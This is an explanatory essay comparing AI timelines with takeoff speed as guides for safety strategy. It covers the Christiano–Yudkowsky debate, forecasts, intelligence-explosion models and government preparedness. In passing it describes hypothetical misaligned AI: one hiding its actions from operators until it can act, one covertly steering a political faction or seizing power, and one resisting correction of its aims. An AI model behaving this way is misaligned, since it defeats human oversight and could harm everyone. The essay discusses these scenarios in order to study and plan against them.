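# Should AI safety strategy be driven more by timelines or by takeoff speed?

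## What timelines and takeoff speed measure

AI safety strategy is the work of deciding what to do, and when, so that the arrival of very capable AI does not end in disaster. AI companies, governments, funders and individual researchers all do some of this work, and their plans rely on forecasts. For more than a decade, much of the discussion has been about two of them: when AI will match human experts ("timelines"), and how long it will then take to go far beyond them ("takeoff speed"). Planners disagree about which of the two should guide a plan. Some of that disagreement is substantive, and some arises because people use the same terms for different measurements.

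### Timelines and their milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as AGI. Without the milestone, the forecast is close to useless, because some of the possible milestones could be years apart. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of the milestones people may be forecasting: a system with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, an open AI takeover, human extinction, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how the transition turns out.

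Careful forecasters therefore name their milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, often uses two. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good that a company would give up all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, rather than give up AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that SAR will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

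### Takeoff as a gap between two dates

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how short that period is. Anyone who predicts when takeoff will start and how long it will last therefore also predicts when it will end. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2030 and a two-year takeoff expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically everything) in 2032.

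If this person decides that a weaker system, due in 2028, already counts as AGI, and keeps 2032 as the end date, the takeoff doubles in length even though the expected course of the technology hasn't changed. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people with the very shortest timelines tend to use a weaker definition of AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer than they would under a stricter one. A single forecaster's estimates can also depend on the endpoints. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff of under a year when counting from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and about 10% when counting only the tasks of AI research.

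Recent forecasts increasingly give both dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster and essayist Patel (2026) puts AI as good as the best human AI researchers at most a couple of years away, and AI as good as the best experts in every field at 2030 or sooner. Because both dates are uncertain and move together (if the first slips, so does the second), subtracting one from the other does not give Patel's takeoff forecast. The same applies to SAR and TED-AI. But in any scenario where SAR and TED-AI both arrive in 2027, the gap between them is under twelve months.

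### Fast is different from discontinuous

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, measures the size of such a jump in years. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts the years that progress at the old pace would have taken to produce the same improvement. If a score has climbed two points a year and a new system adds twenty at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

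A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump in capability. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on it is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. A takeoff could also include a jump and still be slow, if a laboratory stumbled on AGI in one leap and then needed fifteen years to get much further.

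Many writers cause confusion by saying "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one, and tentatively predicts that it would.

Whether a takeoff looks gradual also depends on which quantity is measured. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, argued that gradual technical progress can have abrupt effects. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators does nothing suspicious, because it expects them to catch it. An AI that can hide everything may act, and perhaps only two hours of development separate the two. The ability to hide grows gradually, but the operators go suddenly from no trouble to a great deal of it.

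### Bostrom's yardstick and Christiano's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. By AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most people still have this definition in mind. But "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" are both vague, so Cotra prefers to look at progress in physical technology. The moderate category is also too broad for today's debate. It includes both six months and eight years, and much of the argument is about which of those is nearer the truth. The definition also leaves out everything that happens before human-level AI.

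In 2018, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote that the disagreement about takeoff speed is over what happens before superintelligent AI exists. He proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

A "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast, and in the slow scenario this comes before a year in which output grows 100%. Christiano has compared this scenario to the Industrial Revolution sped up ten to a hundred times.

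Large effects before AGI are also part of the test. Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it comes first, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact as AGI itself. On this view, the strongest systems emerge in a world that weaker systems have already transformed. Christiano described this as AI having "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous because slow takeoff brings the impact sooner only relative to the date of superintelligence. People who believe in slow takeoff usually put that date later, so the impact may also come later relative to today. Yudkowsky seems right at least that Christiano's phrasing holds the date of superintelligence fixed, although the two camps disagreed about that date.

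A little arithmetic shows how narrow the line between the two verdicts can be. In the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considers an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work and AI output triples every year. Hold human output flat at 100, and start the clock four years before AI catches up:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
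|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output rises from 101 to 200 over the first four years, just short of doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would push it past that mark. So this counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, it would count as a fast one. Yet even in the slow version, economic statistics would look fairly normal until year 2 or 3. Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff than the model shows, because people and AI should produce more together than separately. Another commenter thinks this effect is small enough to ignore, but says they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about it.

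In the same comments, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. His views had shifted more by a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), in which he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If that happened and output rose quickly afterwards, the takeoff would count as fast under his test, because there would have been no time for the four-year doubling.

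### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has argued that world output is the wrong measure for both timelines and takeoff speed. Planners need to know when the point of no return comes, because safety work done after it is wasted. Growth in output and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones, and each after its own lag. There is no obvious reason for them to coincide, so either could come years before the other.

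Kokotajlo thinks it reasonably likely that the point of no return comes before AI speeds up economic growth. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a single copy might be enough to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Speeding up the whole economy also takes time, because it requires new products, new factories and fights with incumbent firms. Taking power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad aims might not even need to conquer anyone if the authorities kept believing that a defective safety method had worked, as plenty of respectable people would be telling them. Governments could also keep their best systems to themselves, in which case the growth would never show up in the figures. Yudkowsky holds a starker version of this view and expects world output to stay on trend until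 the world abruptly ends.

If any of this is right, a forecast that dates transformative AI to the first year of doubled output can be accurate even if it is too late to act by then.

Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano replied that the leading country already looked unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while the world rate had stayed under 0.1% for most of history. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products have short development cycles and companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one exists.

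Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return could come either before or after economic output accelerates. That uncertainty is enough to make output a poor warning sign for planners, and the table above suggests that output would give short notice even if Christiano is right.

### What a planner could watch instead

The point of no return is no easier to observe, because it will probably be a gradual loss of influence that people can date only afterwards, if at all. So it matters in practice whether any observable indicator changes before GDP does.

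METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The estimated speed-up rose enough, and early enough, to change people's plans, but the forecasters who follow such measures most closely had not expected it. The estimate also covers only one company and has a wide margin of error.

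The other candidate measures also have problems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they object that nobody knows what length would amount to fully automated coding. They now prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extrapolate. (Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast score 0.5, and one doubling later they work twice as fast.) Revenue is easier to check from outside, but it is closer to GDP and has some of the same lag. It can also suggest the opposite trend from other measures. One of the questions in Patel's interview was why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of AI progress had doubled.

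These measures all track how fast AI is improving, not whether people are losing control of it. Kokotajlo tries to capture loss of control by calling takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return has small failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm about the risk, many developers near the frontier, and new technology that has already made the world strange. These features are much closer to what a planner cares about than a growth rate is. But this definition doesn't give a length of time, and two people could live through the same takeoff and disagree about whether it was slow.

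### Four worlds

Invented dates make the difference between the two quantities easier to see. Suppose two worlds both reach AGI at the start of 2030. One of them reaches superintelligence in six months, the other in eight years. A further world reaches AGI only in 2040 and then takes six months. Adding the missing combination gives a two-by-two:

| | AGI at the start of 2030 | AGI at the start of 2040 |
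|---|---|---|
| **Six-month takeoff** | Early and fast: superintelligence in mid-2030 | Late and fast: superintelligence in mid-2040 |
| **Eight-year takeoff** | Early and slow: superintelligence at the start of 2038 | Late and slow: superintelligence at the start of 2048 |

Two forecasters who each expected one of the early worlds would agree on when AGI arrives but disagree by seven and a half years on superintelligence. The early-and-slow and late-and-fast worlds reach superintelligence only two years apart, in 2038 and 2040. Someone who forecasts only that milestone would treat them as nearly the same future, even though in 2035 people in the early-and-slow world have lived with human-level AI for five years and people in the late-and-fast world have never seen it.

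The dates alone do not determine the result of Christiano's test. Eight years is ample time for a four-year doubling of output, but output could stay near trend throughout if governments kept AGI out of most of the economy.

Forecasters usually spread their probability across more than one cell. In the debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also gives around a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. People also prefer some cells to others. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for early and slow, which it associates with OpenAI.

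## How takeoff speed changes a safety plan

The early-and-fast and early-and-slow worlds need very different safety plans, even though AGI arrives on the same date in both. Takeoff speed affects how much warning people get from weaker systems, who does the safety work, how much a lead over rivals is worth, and how long people can get help from AI roughly as capable as they are. Many of the arguments about these effects go back to a 2008 debate.

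### One project or many

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how the AI revolution would unfold. Scott Alexander recounts the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and share in the gains. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built a human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own research would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. He thought a single project could then get far ahead of everyone else.

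Yudkowsky thinks people have to solve alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) in advance, because they would have little warning and no slightly weaker AI to practise on. If the first powerful AI had the wrong aims, it could stop anyone from correcting them, so there might be no second try. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists "the need for a theory of Friendliness" among the main topics of the exchange. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, spent years on this kind of theory. One attraction of the sudden scenario was that a team that got the theory right would control the whole process and could skip the usual lobbying of governments.

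In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its new top priority was public communication and policy change, in the hope that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time, though it continued some technical research. Part of its new hope came from events such as the release of ChatGPT, which had made many people more willing to discuss extinction risk. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a takeoff without warning, because a system far weaker than AGI had changed the political climate.

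### How much warning weaker systems give

Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate with his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in September 2021. The two then argued directly, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano predicts that AI will become steadily more useful in each field until its output matches people's. The length of takeoff depends on how long AI takes to become "twice as impactful", which he puts at around a year. He also expects self-improvement to be gradual, with AI at some point doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and then again three months after that. Christiano reasons that if some system could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it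 in a month, and would have done so first.

Yudkowsky thinks a small improvement in AI can have a very large effect if it crosses a threshold. If each fission in a nuclear pile sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows exponentially. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. So an AI with 95% of the necessary technology might have very little effect on the world, while its successor might destroy it.

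Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas AI companies do select for usefulness and will quickly take any easy improvement. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. Sales then leap, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection didn't train humans to build nuclear plants either, yet a small change to the brain was enough to make them able to. Alexander concludes that the chimpanzee example deserves little weight. It shows that such a leap is possible, but not that companies looking for profit would leave room for one.

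The two models lead to different advice about experiments. If Christiano is right, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and fix what goes wrong. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first where failure would be fatal. But he says they can still learn from experiments and failures before then. For example, they can build toy models of misaligned AI and study how an AI might deceive its operators before any AI does so dangerously. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in such tests would last once an AI could hide what it was doing.

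Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. Yudkowsky pointed out that rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories during Covid once they had most of their own doses. Christiano largely agrees. He expects no clear "fire alarm", and Covid made him less confident that humanity rises to new challenges. Companies can also sell useful AI without solving alignment. They have good reason to train away failures that customers notice, which could leave hidden ones in place. So although a slow takeoff gives researchers more to learn from, the people in charge may not become much more worried.

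Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find forecasts that would distinguish their models, because both expected fairly ordinary growth for some time, and Yudkowsky's version differs mainly in how it ends. One candidate was the amount of money in AI before any catastrophe. Christiano imagined trillions of dollars of investment, and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulation would keep AI out of most industries.

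Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up comparing forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that in 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that AI had met the condition they forecast.

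If one forecaster gives an event a 16% chance and another gives it 8%, the event shifts the odds towards the first by two to one. If AI had failed, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by only 92 to 84. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would change his mind less if AI won without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. The research group Epoch AI judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth much harder than any AI had solved.

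Christiano had also warned that the forecasts had little to do with whether progress is continuous in fields where many people work, since few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The result is decent evidence that he expected AI to succeed at mathematics later than it did, but much weaker evidence that takeoff will be sudden.

### Who does the alignment work

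In a fast takeoff, the danger doesn't become much more obvious before it arrives, so people who were already worried do most of the research on it, and their task is to solve the problem. In a slow takeoff, AI companies will run into many alignment problems in their own products and pay large teams to fix them. People who start early should look for the problems those teams will miss. For example, companies will surely try using AI to help people check the output of other AI, because the idea is obvious. An early researcher can add more by finding out where that method fails.

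Work on the fundamentals can still be worthwhile in a slow takeoff. The many patches that keep a self-driving car on the road may not help align a superintelligence. Some research also takes years however many people work on it, because each step builds on the one before. And once researchers have a solution, every developer with enough computing power must still understand and apply it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, think a slow takeoff could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work, done by people who know what kind of AI they are dealing with. They conclude that anyone who can influence the speed should push for a slow takeoff, but that researchers should aim today's safety work at a fast one, because so few other people will have worked on safety if takeoff is fast.

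A toy calculation shows how strong the second point can be. Suppose a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much work as a fast one, and the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. A unit aimed at a fast takeoff then does 100 times as much good, if a fast takeoff happens, as a unit aimed at a slow takeoff does if a slow one happens. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 10% chance, the unit aimed at it is worth about eleven times as much in expectation (0.1 × 100 against 0.9 × 1).

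This assumes that extra work can make a difference in a fast takeoff. If the problem is too hard to solve in the time available, the work is wasted. A reply in the essay's comments suggests correcting for this only modestly, because none of the arguments about how hard alignment is seem very robust.

The two conclusions can also conflict over a particular technology. AI modelled on the brain would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But it might also be worse at improving itself for the same reason, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise that researchers may assume a fast takeoff when choosing technical projects, but that nobody should assume one when choosing a strategy, because the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is.

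### How much a lead is worth

A lead matters more when technology advances faster. Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, AI produces in each calendar year. A six-month lead equals one year of progress at the old pace if AI doubles that pace, and fifty years if AI multiplies it by 100. In the fastest scenarios, the same lead could mean weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, and probably a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

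Many people expect a slow takeoff to prevent any one project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because projects would trade and steal technology and weaker ones would form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo disputes that in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Christiano's own comparison shows why the worry is reasonable. If the transition is like the Industrial Revolution sped up ten to a hundred times, a six-month lead is equivalent to a lead of five to fifty years during the Industrial Revolution. An army from 1890 would have easily defeated one from 1840.

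In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based a plan on keeping a lead over rival countries during a fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit about a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A rival who stole the trained model or the methods behind it could then wipe out the whole lead, so the plan calls for AI companies to protect both from foreign spies. Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to end up running AI development as a national project. A country with a lead of a year or two can spend some of that time on alignment, which it probably couldn't do with a lead of two months.

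Rival states can also foresee a decisive lead, though. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 paper whose authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that even the prospect of one could provoke international conflict. Christiano made a similar objection to "pivotal acts", in which one developer uses its AI's power to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. He argued that the same power would let that developer dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. He prefers ordinary policy work, even though the agreements it would need have few precedents.

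### How long near-human AI can help

For a while, AI may be good enough to help with alignment but too weak to overpower people. Christiano expects AI to suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose repairs well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal.

Takeoff speed limits how much work people can do during takeoff. If AI made alignment researchers five times as productive, they would get two and a half years' worth of work done in a six-month takeoff and forty years' worth in an eight-year one. A smooth takeoff could still be short. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano discussed AI progress with doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings would fit into 24 months, though real bottlenecks would presumably make them take longer.

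Much also depends on whether people can check what the AI produces. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field, and he criticises Yudkowsky for arguing that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment. Even if Christiano is right, people don't check work faster just because AI improves faster. A team that needs three months to examine each proposal could examine two in a six-month takeoff and 32 in an eight-year one.

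In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a transition in which AI drives a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Besides AI takeover, they discuss new weapons of mass destruction, small groups seizing power, the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. They argue that people can't leave all of these challenges to aligned superintelligence, because some will arrive before it can help and some chances to deal with them will disappear early. For example, good advice is of little use after a small group has taken power. They want people to prepare now for the urgent challenges and postpone work on those that can safely wait.

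GovAI turns the same concern into advice for governments:

- **Find out what is happening inside AI companies.** Governments should place auditors in the companies and require reports on how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.
- **Be able to steer or stop an intelligence explosion.** The options include safety requirements, a speed limit on capabilities, isolated computer networks and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Governments should also develop the tools to verify an international agreement before they need one.
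- **Prepare everyone else.** This means emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control over AI, as well as ways for citizens and courts to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

Most of this takes longer than six months. A government that waited for proof of a fast takeoff would have to negotiate a treaty and invent a way to verify compliance while the takeoff was under way.

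### Speed against difficulty

In February 2026, Cotra argued that takeoff speed underlies most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. A decade earlier, people disagreed about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even many sceptics expect something they call AGI within ten years, so timelines no longer explain why only some people fear extinction.

Cotra asks what would happen if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve itself for months and then, perhaps within days, create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate the physical industries it depends on, such as chipmaking, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated science might speed up research modestly,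 or only keep it from stagnating. Cotra describes this as a disagreement about timelines, because the sceptics expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the world.

This seems right about the gap between sceptics and everyone else. It explains less about the disagreements among people who all expect a takeoff, some of whom care more about how hard alignment is. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky imagined crude AI doubling world output over four years, with AGI arriving only after another four, which would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yudkowsky's response was "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." If alignment requires generations of theoretical work, six months and eight years are both too short.

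A slow takeoff also has dangers. Astral Codex Ten quotes a commenter who finds it potentially more frightening than a fast one, because half-transformative systems could keep upsetting everyone's plans, and fairly dumb ones could kill everybody first. Safe AI might also have to compete with unsafe AI that was already deployed. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers several features of slow takeoff and concludes that it is more likely to end well overall than a fast one, but not unambiguously safer.

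The best reply to the objection is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Christiano points out that society has put very little total effort into the problem, so MIRI's failure to solve parts of it is weak evidence that they are unsolvable. The effect of speed depends on how much time alignment turns out to need, even with AI's help:

| Time alignment needs | Six-month takeoff | Eight-year takeoff |
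|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Enough | Enough |
| 3 years | Too short | Enough |
| 30 years | Too short | Too short |

Takeoff speed matters only in the middle row. Someone who gave the rows probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% would have good reason to care about speed. They might even ignore the bottom row if they thought a thirty-year halt was so unlikely that their effort would do more good elsewhere. But someone nearly certain of the bottom row, as MIRI was in 2024, should want a very long halt whatever the takeoff speed, and MIRI did.

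## How fast a takeoff the evidence supports

Six-month and eight-year takeoffs call for very different plans, so it would help to know which is more likely. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so for years the evidence came from older technologies and economic models. In autumn 2026, outside researchers also measured how much AI was speeding up AI research at one leading company.

### Jumps in the history of technology

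For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts examined nearly 40 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. It found ten events that clearly produced a jump worth more than a century of progress at the previous pace. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the average was one per trend per thousand years. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts sought out trends that people suspected of jumping.

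This is decent evidence against a takeoff in which AI suddenly leaps far ahead. It is much weaker evidence against fast continuous growth, because a series of ever quicker doublings could transform AI's abilities within two years even if no system were far ahead of the one before it.

Economic history contains large accelerations. Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialised. But these transitions took generations, so they can't show that a similar one could happen within a year.

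### A model without jumps

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, modelled a takeoff with no jumps in it. The model measures AI by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its main inputs are:

- how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the economy's cognitive tasks
- how much less is enough for AI that can do 20% of them
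- how fast spending, chips and algorithms are improving
- how much further improvement each extra unit of research effort buys

As AI takes over more tasks, it adds to the workforce that improves chips and algorithms, and growth speeds up.

Davidson's central guess was that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing that gap would take four years, or less with help from AI. The median result was about three years. Davidson gave about a 10% chance of less than three months and an 80% chance of less than ten years.

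The answer depends heavily on the figure of 10,000, for which there is little direct evidence. With a gap of 100, the same tenfold growth would take two years. The three years also end at full automation, which is roughly where takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins. Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year.

### The software feedback loop

Chips take a long time to design and manufacture, so the fastest route to superintelligence would be for AI to improve its own software on existing chips. Whether this process speeds up or peters out depends on a fairly simple calculation.

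Let S be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research effort. A common model of research says that

growth rate of S = constant × E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become once people have found the easy ones.

While humans do the research, E grows slowly. If AI does it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when r = λ/β is above 1.

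With λ at 0.6, and a first doubling that takes three months, the model gives:

| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.07 times | 42 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 22 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 times | 14 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If r stayed above 1 forever, S would become infinite in finite time, so the formula must fail before then. But over the first thousandfold improvement, the starting pace matters about as much as r. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take 14 months even in the top row, where growth is slowing.

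In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that r would be about 1.2 when AI first automates AI research, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Allowing for r to fall as software approaches its limits, they gave about a 60% chance that AI would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

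Nobody knows where those limits are. One estimate, based on how model size and training data trade off against each other, implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts this estimate in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

### Objections from Epoch AI

Researchers at Epoch AI have raised several objections to this argument. The first is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. If neither can replace the other, a million brilliant AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

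Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models the compute bottleneck with a standard economic formula, in which a parameter ρ describes how easily ideas can replace experiments. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to replace them. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, though that would still fit more than two years of progress into a month. If ideas and experiments have equal weight, the maximum speedup is 2^(−1/ρ), which is fourfold at ρ = −0.5 and twofold at ρ = −1. The bottleneck could therefore be almost irrelevant or nearly decisive, depending on ρ, and Epoch AI has said it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

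In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour could replace compute fairly easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, it could hardly replace compute at all. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to settle which version is right.

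Another objection is that some advances work only at scale. Josephson's guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Automated researchers with little compute for experiments might miss the next one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of such advances, whose benefits grew as companies trained larger models. Most of the rest might come from better data. If so, past progress overstates what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

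In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this lowers r but thinks the effect is small. Suppose an algorithm improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at a small scale and 4 at a scale a thousand times larger. Measuring the gain only after that thousandfold growth would badly overstate it. But companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent one, and compute grows far less than a thousandfold between the two.

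In Davidson's invented example, a company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would have needed 10^26 with last year's algorithms, a gain of about 3.3 times. At last year's scale, the new algorithms would have reduced the operations needed by a factor of 2.5. Because r depends on growth rates, the two gains should be compared by their logarithms, and using the smaller gain lowers the estimate of r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. The example shows that a small correction can matter when the central estimate is so close to 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real figures.

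Ho and Whitfill make a more basic criticism in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which is that the data behind estimates of r are very poor. For example, counting a laboratory's own researchers misses ideas from elsewhere, and estimates of algorithmic progress are rough averages. Ho and Whitfill suggest controlled experiments to find out how much research suffers when compute is scarce.

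Even so, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research "quite plausible" and says the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. Epoch AI's researchers are less sure how quickly superhuman AI could produce particular technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology, because almost nobody has tried to work it out. One exception is Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that it could double in size within weeks.

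### What AI companies' own data show

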